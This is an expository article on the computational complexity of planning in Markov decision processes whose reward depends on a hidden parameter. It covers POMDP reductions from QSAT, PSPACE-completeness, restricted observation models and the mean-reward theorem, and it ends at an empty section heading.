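# The computational hardness of planning when the reward is hidden

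## Decision processes, hidden reward parameters and complexity classes

Planning with a hidden reward means choosing actions to achieve a goal that the planner cannot see. A kitchen robot, for example, may know what is in every cupboard but not which drink its owner wants. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes whose reward depends on a parameter the planner cannot observe, and they use computational complexity theory to study how much computation it takes to find the best plan.

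### States, actions and observations

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it can see completely. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking a in s. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a fixed horizon of H steps.

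*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) illustrates the model with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Each state records the robot's location (five possibilities), the tidiness of the lab (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is still waiting for coffee, giving 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it is.

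Finding the best policy for such a robot is routine. With one step left, it should take the action with the highest immediate reward. With n steps left, the best total it can expect from state s is

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration, which Bellman introduced in the 1950s, works backwards from the last step and fills in a table with one entry per state and step. For seven actions and 400 states this takes about 7 × 400 × 400 = 1.1 million multiplications per step of the horizon, which a laptop does in a moment.

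A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state directly. After each action, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. For instance, the office robot's sensor might miss the mail in the box. Different states can produce the same observation, so a policy that uses only the latest observation may do badly, and the agent needs some memory of its past actions and observations.

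### A hidden parameter in the reward

Suppose the agent observes the state fully and is uncertain only about the reward. The reward function is R(s, a, θ), where θ is the hidden reward parameter. This parameter is drawn once from a prior over a set Θ before the first step and then stays fixed. The agent knows the prior and the function R, but not the value of θ.

An MDP with a hidden reward parameter θ is a special case of a POMDP. Its states are the pairs (s, θ), of which there are |S| · |Θ|. An action changes s according to T and leaves θ fixed, and the agent observes s but never θ. The reward R(s, a, θ) depends only on the pair and the action, and the prior over Θ becomes part of the distribution over starting states. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this construction for hidden-goal MDPs, in which θ is a person's goal (a dish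 to cook, a folder to open) and the assistant watches what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also derives a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| states, though in its model the human plans too and may act in order to teach. The same construction works for unknown parameters of the dynamics, as in *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022).

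The agent learns about θ from signals, which are observations whose probability depends on θ. Signals include the actions of a person with a goal and answers to questions. A change in the visible state can also be a signal if the transition probabilities depend on the goal, as Fern and colleagues allow. T then takes θ as an additional argument.

The rewards in a POMDP count towards the agent's score, but the definition doesn't require the agent to see them. If the agent does see its reward after each step, the reward should be included in the observations, and it may reveal θ immediately.

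### The belief, and why it is enough

An agent could in principle base each choice on its entire history of actions and observations. It can do equally well with a summary, the belief b, which is its probability distribution over what is hidden given that history. Here the hidden thing is θ. Suppose the agent holds belief b in state s, takes action a and then observes o, where o stands for everything it sees in that step, the next visible state included. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

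b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(o | s, a, θ) / P(o | s, a, b).

The denominator is the overall probability of o, the sum of b(θ) · P(o | s, a, θ) over all θ, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In a general POMDP, the numerator is a sum over every hidden state the world might have just left. When θ is fixed, that sum has only one term. If o is equally likely under every θ, the belief doesn't change.

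Because θ is fixed, evidence about it also never becomes outdated. Once an observation rules out a value of θ, that value's probability stays at zero. Evidence can become outdated when the hidden state changes. In the tiger problem, a standard toy example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two at random, so the agent's belief returns to fifty-fifty, however much it had learned.

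The visible state and the belief together are enough for the agent to act optimally. Consider two histories that end in the same state s with the same belief b. For any action a, the expected reward is the average of R(s, a, θ) under b, and the probability of each observation is P(o | s, a, b), so both are the same after either history. Bayes' rule computes the next belief from s, b, a and o alone. Any plan for the remaining steps therefore has the same value after either history, and the agent does not need to remember which one occurred. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general form of this result, in which the belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the version with a visible state and a belief over θ. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) notes that the visible state alone is not enough for agents in unknown environments, because the optimal policy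 depends on past transitions unless the belief is added to the state.

Adding it produces a new MDP, the belief MDP, whose states are the pairs (s, b) and which the agent observes completely. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as the standard way to turn any POMDP back into an MDP. The equation for value iteration carries over:

Vₙ(s, b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) · R(s, a, θ) + Σ P(o | s, a, b) · Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) ],

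with the first sum over θ and the second over observations. It would be a mistake to conclude that the problem is now as easy as the office robot's. Even with two possible values of θ, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the table of values no longer has finitely many rows. Over a finite horizon the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, but if each step has two possible observations there may be 2ⁿ of them after n steps.

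### Tea or coffee

An assistant is about to serve a person a drink. It believes the person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. Serving the right drink gives a reward of 1, and serving the wrong one gives 0. The assistant may ask first, which gives a reward of −0.2, and the person answers truthfully. Here Θ = {tea, coffee}, the visible state records whether the person has a drink yet, and the answer is the only signal the assistant can get before serving.

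If the assistant serves at once, it serves tea, which is worth 0.6. If it asks first, it always serves the right drink and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it should ask. An assistant that knew θ from the start would earn 1, a benchmark that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and other work call the oracle value.

The best choice depends on the whole belief, not just the most likely θ. Let b be the probability of tea. Serving at once has an expected reward of b or 1 − b, whichever is larger, and asking first has an expected reward of 0.8, so asking is better when b is between 0.2 and 0.8. Tea is the best guess at both b = 0.6 and b = 0.9, but at 0.9 asking would reduce the reward by 0.2 to avoid an expected loss of only 0.1.

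If the answer is correct only 80% of the time, the assistant hears "tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tea is then 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. It hears "coffee" with probability 0.44, and the probability of coffee is then 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. In both cases it should serve what it heard, which gives it a 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8 chance of being right. Subtracting the 0.2 penalty for asking leaves 0.6, the same as serving tea straight away.

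A second question is not worth asking, even if its errors are independent of the first's. If the first answer is "tea", a contradicting "coffee" would only bring the belief in tea back to 0.6, and the assistant would still serve tea. If the first answer is "coffee", a second question would raise the chance of serving the right drink from 0.73 to 0.8, which is too little to justify losing another 0.2 in reward.

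With other numbers, it is better to gather information before acting. The tiger problem is a harsher version of this example. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over a long horizon and with both doors equally likely at the start, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. At 65% accuracy, the required lead is five. All of these models treat asking a question as an ordinary action that carries a penalty and changes the belief.

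### What it means to solve the problem

"Solving" a decision process can refer to several tasks. Complexity theory mostly works with yes-or-no questions, and the usual one here is the threshold problem, which asks whether some policy achieves an expected total reward of at least B, given the model, the horizon and the number B. In the tea-or-coffee example with a truthful answer and two steps, such a policy exists for B = 0.8 but not for B = 0.81.

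A second task is to compute the value, which is the best expected total. Anyone who can compute the value can answer the threshold problem by comparing the value with the threshold. Anyone who can answer the threshold problem can also find the value by repeated halving, asking whether it is at least 0.5, then 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and so on. With a finite horizon and the encoding described below, the value is a fraction whose denominator has a manageable number of digits, so a manageable number of threshold questions determines it exactly.

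The third task is to find a policy, which can be hard even to write down. Amato (2026) counts the possible policies in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A policy for a POMDP has to assign an action to every possible history of observations. With two observations and ten steps there are 1,023 such histories, and with three actions there are 3¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 489 digits. However, an agent does not need to write out a whole policy. For each available action, it can compute the value of what remains, then take the best action, observe, update its belief and repeat. A fast method for the threshold problem would therefore also let the agent act optimally, one step at a time.

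"Fast" means fast relative to the size of the input, so the way the input is written matters. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard convention, in which tables list all transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards, each entry is a ratio of two binary integers, and the horizon is in unary, so a horizon of H takes H marks to write.

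When the horizon is written in unary, an algorithm's running time is measured against the horizon itself rather than the number of digits needed to write it. A horizon of one million takes a million marks in unary but only twenty digits in binary. An algorithm that steps through the horizon therefore takes time polynomial in the size of a unary input but exponential in the size of a binary one. The encoding matters even for fully visible MDPs. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that choosing an optimal first action is complete for exponential time (EXPTIME) when the horizon is in binary. Part of the difficulty is that a value may halve at every step, so writing it exactly can take exponentially many digits.

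The use of tables matters just as much. Boutilier and colleagues note that state spaces grow exponentially with the number of features. Twenty more yes-or-no features would multiply the office robot's 400 states by about a million. Θ can also be too large to list in a table, as in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which studies an assistant in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in |Θ| counts as fast under the standard convention but is useless in that environment.

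### Complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within a given limit on time or memory. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the input size. The threshold problem for MDPs with a unary horizon is in P because value iteration solves it in polynomial time.

NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a formula can be given values that make the formula true. Values that do so are the proof, and they are quick to check, but finding them may mean trying 2ⁿ combinations for n variables.

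PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Its standard example is QSAT, which asks whether a formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is true. The order of the quantifiers matters because, for true-or-false variables, "for every x there exists a y that differs from x" is true, but "there exists a y that differs from every x" is false. A program can solve QSAT by trying the values one after another and reusing the same memory. The threshold problem for finite-horizon POMDPs is exactly as hard as QSAT.

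In NEXP, the proof of a yes-answer may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. The natural example from planning is a team of agents that share one reward but each see only their own observations. Amato lists optimal planning as in P for MDPs, in PSPACE for POMDPs and NEXP-complete for such teams.

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, x² = 2 and x > 0 have the solution √2, but √2 has no finite decimal expansion, so one cannot simply write it out as a proof, as one would for a problem in NP. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time. It lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE, and its exact place is still open, according to *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025). *The Existential Theory of the Reals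 as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer and Cardinal, 2024) collects complete problems from geometry, graph drawing and game theory. The class is relevant to planning because the action probabilities of a randomised policy are real numbers.

Undecidable problems lie beyond all of these, since no algorithm can answer them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Some planning problems in POMDPs over an infinite horizon are also undecidable.

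In the sequence P, NP, ∃ℝ, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXP, each class contains the one before it, but whether the containments are strict is mostly unknown. The time hierarchy theorem, which shows that more time allows a computer to solve more problems, implies that P differs from EXPTIME and therefore from NEXP. Problems complete for either of those two classes therefore provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. No such proof is known for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) describes P ≠ PSPACE as widely believed and reports scant progress towards proving it over the decades. It takes a step in that direction by showing that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in memory of roughly √(t log t). It follows that some problems solvable in memory proportional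 to the input size n need nearly n² time. Separating P from PSPACE would require extending this lower bound from n² to every fixed power of n. Until then, PSPACE-completeness is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Reductions

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If one exists, a fast algorithm for Y gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

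Satisfiability, for instance, reduces to the existential theory of the reals. Each true-or-false variable x becomes a real number with the condition x(1 − x) = 0, so it must be 0 or 1. A clause like "x or not y or z" becomes the inequality x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1, which fails only when all three parts of the clause are false. The equations and inequalities have a common solution exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, and they can be written down in time proportional to the formula's length. This reduction shows that ∃ℝ contains NP.

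Converting to states (s, θ) reduces planning with a hidden reward parameter to planning in a POMDP. This shows that the hidden-reward problem is no harder than general POMDP planning, so polynomial memory is enough to solve it, but it may still be easier. Proving that the hidden-reward problem is hard requires a reduction in the opposite direction, which starts from a problem such as QSAT and builds from it an assistant, a set of possible goals and a stream of signals.

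## Why exact planning under partial observability is PSPACE-complete

An agent's best policy can be computed quickly when the agent sees the full state, but probably not when it sees only part of it. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in a fully observed MDP, for which fast methods were already known, is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in P, and computer scientists generally expect that using many processors will not speed up such problems dramatically. The paper also proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. It showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard by a reduction from QSAT, and that it is in PSPACE by giving an algorithm that solves it in polynomial memory.

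### Turning a formula into a planning problem

The formula "there exists an x such that for every y there exists a z such that (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)" is true. Setting x to true satisfies the first clause, and setting z equal to y is the only way to satisfy the other two.

The reduction turns this formula into a game that an agent plays against chance:

1. A random draw selects one of the three clauses, each with probability 1/3. The agent doesn't see which.
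2. The agent sets x to true or false.
3. A fair coin sets y, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent sets z.
5. If the selected clause is false under these values, the agent receives a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0.

The threshold is B = 0. Since no reward is positive, the agent reaches an expected total of 0 only if it never loses. An agent that sets x to true and sets z to match the coin never loses, whichever clause the draw selected.

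Moving z in front of y makes the formula false, because no single z equals both possible values of y. The agent must now set z before the coin lands. If it sets z to true, the clause "y or not z" fails when y is false. If it sets z to false, "not y or z" fails when y is true. Either way, the agent loses when the draw selected the clause that can fail and the coin gives y the value that makes it fail, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Its best expected total is therefore −1/6, and the answer to the threshold problem is no.

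An agent that could see the clause would win this second game every time, even though the formula is false. It would set z to true for "not y or z", set z to false for "y or not z", and set x to true for "x or y". Hiding the clause forces the agent to choose values that satisfy all three at once.

The same argument works for any formula of this kind. With m clauses and u "for all" variables, every combination of a clause and a sequence of coin results has probability 1/(m · 2ᵘ). A policy with an expected total of 0 can't lose on any of them. Nothing the agent observes depends on the clause, so it sets the same values whichever clause was drawn, and those values must satisfy every clause. The policy therefore chooses the "there exists" variables so that the formula holds however the coins land, which is possible only if the formula is true. Randomising doesn't help, because if a randomised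 policy never loses, neither does any choice it might make.

A reduction also has to be fast, so the POMDP must not be much larger than the formula. Recording the values of all n variables in the state would require 2ⁿ states. Instead, the agent has to remember the values, and the state holds only the selected clause, the current variable, the value that variable has just received (if any) and one bit for whether the clause is already satisfied. If the clause is "x or y" and the agent sets x to true, the bit switches to "satisfied" and stays there.

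Each variable takes two steps, one to set it and one to show the result. The construction uses six states for each clause-variable pair, two final states per clause, and one starting state. The example has 61 states and a horizon of 2n + 2 = 8 steps. The horizon grows with the number of variables, not the number of clauses, because each play of the game tests only one clause. The printed proof gave the horizon as 2m + 2, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected it to 2n + 2 in a one-line *Erratum*.

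### How close this comes to a hidden parameter

The selected clause is much like the hidden reward parameter θ. It is drawn once from a known distribution, never changes, and determines whether the agent loses at the end. The agent's belief about the clause doesn't change during the game, because no observation is more likely under one clause than under another.

The remaining difference is that the bit changes during play and the agent can't see it, whereas a planner with a hidden reward parameter sees the whole of s. Making the bit visible would break the proof, because an agent that saw it switch on after setting x to true would learn that the selected clause contains x. Dropping the bit and storing all the variables' values in s instead would take exponentially many states. The 1987 proof therefore doesn't carry over to hidden rewards as it stands, and a hardness proof for hidden-goal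 MDPs needs a different construction.

The game also shows why preparing in advance is unlikely to help. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an optimal policy most likely can't be implemented with polynomial memory and polynomial time per decision, however long the precomputation. Suppose every true formula had a short program that played the game perfectly and quickly. A formula would then be true exactly when there exists a short program whose choices satisfy every clause for every sequence of coin results. That statement has two layers of quantifiers, however many the original formula had, and complexity theorists doubt that every QSAT instance can be rewritten this way.

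Scoring policies by risk instead of by average reward doesn't make the problem easier. For example, if the score is the average reward minus a penalty for its variance, it is 0 in the formula game only if the agent never loses, so the reduction still works. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) reports PSPACE-hardness for the expected value and three risk measures, in a broader model where an adversary may choose new transition probabilities at every step.

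### Why polynomial memory is enough

Depth-first search can solve a finite-horizon POMDP in polynomial memory. The possible histories form a tree that branches on the agent's actions and the observations that follow. The algorithm follows one branch to its end, records its value, then backtracks and tries the next.

Along the way it keeps a weight w(s) for each state s. This is the probability that the world produces the observations so far and is now in s, given the agent's actions. If the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new weights are

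w′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σ w(s) · T(s, a, s′),

where O(s′, z) is the probability of observing z in state s′ and the sum runs over s. The best total with n steps left is

Wₙ(w) = max over a of [ Σ w(s) · R(s, a) + Σ Wₙ₋₁(w′) ],

where the second sum runs over the possible observations z, each with its own w′. This is the equation for the belief MDP without the division in Bayes' rule. Leaving out the division builds the probability of each observation into the weights.

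At each level of the tree, the algorithm stores the current weights, the action and observation it is trying, a running sum and the best total found so far. It overwrites these when it backtracks, so it needs at most one such record per step of the horizon. The numbers also stay short enough, because each step multiplies the denominator of the weights by at most C², where C is the common denominator of all probabilities in the model. The number of digits therefore grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

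The running time, however, grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, ten steps give 6¹⁰ complete histories, about 60 million. Twenty steps give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, while the number of records in memory only doubles. The procedure closely resembles the one that solves QSAT by trying each variable's values in turn. The maximum over actions corresponds to "there exists", and the sum over observations corresponds to "for all".

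### What the exact algorithms compute

Depth-first search finds the best value for one starting belief, whereas the standard exact algorithms represent plans as vectors and find the best value for every belief at once.

Fix a plan, meaning a first action and a rule for what to do after each possible sequence of observations. Let α(s) be the plan's expected total if the current hidden state is s. The list of these numbers, one per state, is the plan's alpha-vector. Under belief b the plan is worth Σ b(s) · α(s). If Γ is the set of alpha-vectors of all available plans, the best value is

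V(b) = max over α in Γ of Σ b(s) · α(s).

In the tea-or-coffee example with truthful answers, only three plans matter. Serving tea has the vector (1, 0), where the first number is the plan's value for a tea drinker and the second is its value for a coffee drinker. Serving coffee has (0, 1), and asking before serving has (0.8, 0.8). Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of tea, and the highest line changes at the familiar limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

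The algorithm starts from the end of the horizon and adds one step at a time, an operation known as a backup. To build a longer plan, it picks a first action a and then, for each observation z, one of the existing vectors α_z to continue with. The new vector is

α′(s) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z) · α_z(s′),

where the sum runs over s′ and z. There are |A| choices for the action and |Γ| choices for each of the |Z| observations, so one backup produces at most |A| · |Γ|^|Z| vectors.

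With no steps left, there is a single vector of zeros. For two actions and two observations, there are at most 2 vectors after one backup, 8 after two, 128 after three and 32,768 after four. A fifth backup raises the bound to more than two billion. Each bound equals the number of deterministic policies for that many steps, so unless the algorithm shortens the list, it enumerates every policy.

Practical algorithms therefore discard every vector that is not the best at any belief. For example, asking the person and then serving tea regardless has the vector (0.8, −0.2), which is lower than (1, 0) in both places, so the algorithm can drop it. Pruning can greatly shorten the list but isn't guaranteed to. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) name incremental pruning, with a refinement, as the best exact algorithm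 of its day, and report that exact algorithms for finite horizons take at least exponential time in the worst case. They prove similar limits for approximation, but also note that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many individual POMDPs. PSPACE-completeness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance (unless P = PSPACE), but a particular assistant's planning problem may be nothing like the formula game.

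### Which restrictions make planning easier

Researchers have looked for conditions that remove the difficulty. In *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) varied how much the agent sees, how compactly the model is written, what kind of policy the agent may use and the number of actions relative to states. They found that the decision problem is complete for a known complexity class in almost every case. The classes in their earlier technical report, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), range from nondeterministic logarithmic space, whose problems suit parallel computers, to exponential space.

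Bovy and colleagues collected the results for several kinds of observation over a finite horizon and supplied the missing ones:

| What the agent observes | With randomness | With deterministic transitions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| The full state (MDP) | in P | in P |
| Nothing (blind) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The full state or nothing, with some chance of seeing each state (semi-observable) | NP-complete | in P |
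| The full state or some other observation, with some chance of seeing each state (revealing) | PSPACE-complete | in P |
| Anything (general POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

A blind agent receives no information after the start, so its policy is a fixed sequence of actions. That sequence is the short proof that NP requires, and a computer can check it by updating the state probabilities at each step and adding up the expected rewards. The proof of NP-hardness uses the formula game without any "for all" variables. The agent sets every variable itself, and the only random event left is the initial draw of the clause. The agent's sequence of actions reaches an expected total of 0 exactly when it satisfies every clause, so deciding whether such a sequence exists is the satisfiability problem.

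Everything after that draw is deterministic, so the same game shows that deterministic POMDPs are NP-hard. They are in NP because a fixed deterministic policy can produce at most one history for each possible starting state. Only the decisions along those histories matter, and there are at most |S| · H of them, few enough to write down and check. Planning with a hidden reward parameter is a deterministic POMDP if the starting state is known and the transitions and signals are deterministic functions of the state, θ and the actions. The agent then has at most |Θ| histories to plan for.

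Both the transitions and the observations must be deterministic here. Lusena and colleagues note that a POMDP with random observations can always be rewritten as one with deterministic observations, with only a polynomial increase in size. The rewritten model includes the sensor's noise in the state, so the noise becomes part of the transitions. Planning with deterministic transitions and a noisy sensor can therefore be as hard as planning with random transitions and a noiseless sensor.

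*On the Complexity of Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, 1996) shows that finding an optimal strategy remains NP-hard even when a fixed bound limits how many states can share an observation, although polynomial-time approximation becomes possible. A problem with a hidden reward parameter θ ∈ Θ satisfies such a bound if Θ is small and fixed and the visible state s includes the latest signal, because exactly |Θ| pairs (s, θ) then share each observation.

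### Occasional glimpses of the state

In a revealing POMDP, every state has some probability of producing an observation that identifies it uniquely. Bovy and colleagues proved that planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the agent learns the exact state this way with probability 1/2 at every step.

The proof keeps the states, transitions and rewards of the formula game and adds the revelations. If the formula is true, the agent can ignore the revelations and still reach a total of 0. If the formula is false, no revelation ever comes with probability (1/2)ᴴ, and the agent then has to play as in the original game, where any policy sometimes loses. Because rewards are never positive, runs with revelations can't offset these losses, so the expected total stays below 0.

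In the version of the example where the agent sets z before the coin lands, the agent has three chances to see the clause before setting z, and it misses all of them with probability 1/8. Its best expected total is therefore −1/8 × 1/6 = −1/48, compared with −1/6 without revelations. The revelations remove most of the loss, but the threshold problem is to decide whether the loss is exactly zero. Bovy and colleagues' theorem thus concerns exact planning, and its proof does not rule out that revelations make good approximate plans much easier to find.

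In a semi-observable MDP, each observation either reveals the state or is blank. The agent can base its choice on the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time. If its policy is deterministic, these three facts determine its actions since then, and because every observation since then has been blank, they also determine its belief. An optimal policy therefore fits in a table. For the office robot, with 400 states and a horizon of 20 steps, the table has 84,020 entries. Of these, 400 × 210 cover each combination of a state, a time of seeing it and a current time, and the other 20 cover the case in which the robot has never seen the state. A computer can check such a table in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, by the blind formula game with revelations added.

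The revealing and semi-observable models differ only in what the agent observes when the state stays hidden. After a blank, the agent only needs to remember that time has passed, but an informative observation, such as the result of a coin flip in the formula game, may affect what it should do many steps later. The number of possible sequences of such observations grows exponentially.

When transitions and observations are deterministic, both models become easy because any state that is revealed with positive probability is revealed every time. The agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP.

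### Limiting the agent's memory

Another approach is to look for the best policy that is small enough to write down. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed set of memory states. The current memory state determines the action, and each observation moves the controller to its next memory state. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) compares several classes of these controllers for infinite-horizon problems in which later costs count for less.

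Deciding whether some deterministic controller of polynomial size meets a given target cost is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed controller by solving a system of linear equations. The problem is also NP-hard, even when the agent can see the full state. For deterministic controllers without memory, which choose an action from the latest observation alone, the problem is NP-complete in general. It is easy when that observation is the full state, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind.

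Controllers that randomise can perform better than deterministic ones, but the best one may be harder to find. Vlassis and colleagues studied the simplest kind, which has no observations or memory and draws its action from the same probability distribution at every step. They proved that finding the best distribution is NP-hard by a reduction from the independent-set problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a network has a set of at least a given number of nodes with no two joined by an edge.

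In a network formed by the eight corners of a cube, each corner is both a state and an action, and choosing a corner moves the agent there. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it chooses its current corner or one of that corner's three neighbours. Apart from a constant that comes from the starting position, its expected penalty is the probability that two independent draws from its distribution give the same corner or neighbouring ones. An agent that always chooses the same corner has an expected penalty of 1. The agent does best by drawing evenly from a largest independent set, which here is four corners, no two of them neighbours. Its expected penalty is then 1/4, the probability that both draws give the same corner. In general, the lowest expected penalty is 1 divided by the size of the largest independent set, by a theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965. Finding the best distribution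 therefore also gives that size.

The decision problem for randomised controllers is in PSPACE, because a system of polynomial inequalities can express it. Nobody knows whether it is in NP, and a second reduction suggests why this is hard to settle. Suppose the agent starts in one of n rooms at random and can't see which. Room i costs cᵢ per step, and only action i leads out of it. The agent should try the exits of rooms with higher costs more often, and Vlassis and colleagues calculated that the best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs. Deciding whether some controller meets a target cost is then at least as hard as deciding whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ is at most some whole number d. Many researchers have tried to determine the complexity of this square-root problem since the 1970s. The usual conjecture is that it is in P, but nobody has proved that it is even in NP.

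Randomising does not help if the controller also has a clock and the horizon is finite. The controller can then use a different distribution at each step. If the distributions at all other steps stay fixed, the expected total is a weighted average of the totals the individual actions would give, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. Bovy and colleagues use this fact to show that finding the best controller with a clock and a given, polynomially large number of memory states is NP-complete. Without a clock, the controller must use the same distribution at every step and the expected total is no longer a simple average, which is why the agent on the cube can gain from randomising.

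A small controller may also earn less reward than the best policy overall. Consider a formula game where 20 coins land first and the agent must then set 20 variables to match them. The winning strategy is to copy the coins, but a controller needs about a million memory states to do this, because it must distinguish all 2²⁰ possible sequences of results, and any smaller controller sometimes loses.

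## Why a hidden reward is easy when nothing reveals it

If the tea-or-coffee assistant can't ask its question, it serves tea, which has the higher average reward. The same method works in problems with many states and steps, as long as the agent never observes anything that depends on θ. The agent can replace the unknown reward with its average and solve an ordinary MDP, which takes polynomial time.

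### The mean-reward theorem

Assume that the agent sees the state at every step and that θ affects only the reward. The starting state and the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, nor do any human actions the agent sees, and the agent doesn't see the rewards it earns. Let b be the agent's belief about θ at the start. The mean-reward MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the original problem, and its reward is

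R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a, θ),

where the sum runs over θ. The theorem is that a policy has the highest expected total reward in the original problem exactly when it is optimal in the mean-reward MDP.

To prove it, take any policy π, including one that randomises or uses the whole history. Let τ be a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and let hₜ be the history up to step t. The probability of τ is

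P(τ | π) = P(s₀) · Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the product runs over the steps. None of these factors contains θ, so the policy produces the same distribution of trajectories whatever the person wants. Its expected total reward is

Σ b(θ) · [ Σ P(τ | π) · Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, θ) ],

with sums over θ, trajectories and steps. Because P(τ | π) is the same for every θ, the average over θ can move inside the other two sums, which gives

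Σ P(τ | π) · Σ R̄(sₜ, aₜ).

This is the expected total reward of π in the mean-reward MDP. Every policy therefore has the same value in both problems, so the same policies are best in both.

The averaging adds little work. For the office robot, with 400 states, seven actions and, say, ten possible values of θ, the averaging takes 28,000 multiplications, compared with 1.1 million for a single step of value iteration. The agent doesn't need to track its belief, because the belief never changes.

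Evidence that arrives before the first step does not make planning harder, because the agent updates b once by Bayes' rule and then plans with the average reward under the new belief.

### Origins of the result

The idea predates its use in robotics. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, considered how to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests. The decision had more than 70 possible outcomes, and patients valued them differently. The paper treats a patient's utilities as random variables with a known prior and plans using the mean utility of each outcome, a solution it calls "easy (and well-known)".

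Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for MDPs in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Their agent watches an expert, assumes that the expert is more likely to take actions with higher long-run value, and computes a probability distribution over reward functions. It then has to choose its own policy.

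Their proof uses an infinite horizon in which each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, with γ below 1. If R is the list of rewards, one per state, and T_π is the table of transition probabilities under a fixed policy π, the policy's values from each starting state are

V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ · R,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in front of R doesn't depend on the reward, so V is linear in R, and the expected value of V is the value under the expected R. The theorem in the paper also covers other ways of combining losses across starting states, such as taking the largest, but linearity only supports the result for expected value.

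Planning with the mean reward is routine, but computing that mean from the expert's behaviour is harder. Ramachandran and Amir estimated it by taking a random walk through the space of reward functions and averaging the ones it visited. They proved that with a uniform prior over suitably scaled rewards, the walk comes within ε of the right distribution after on the order of N² · log(1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states.

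### Paperclips and staples

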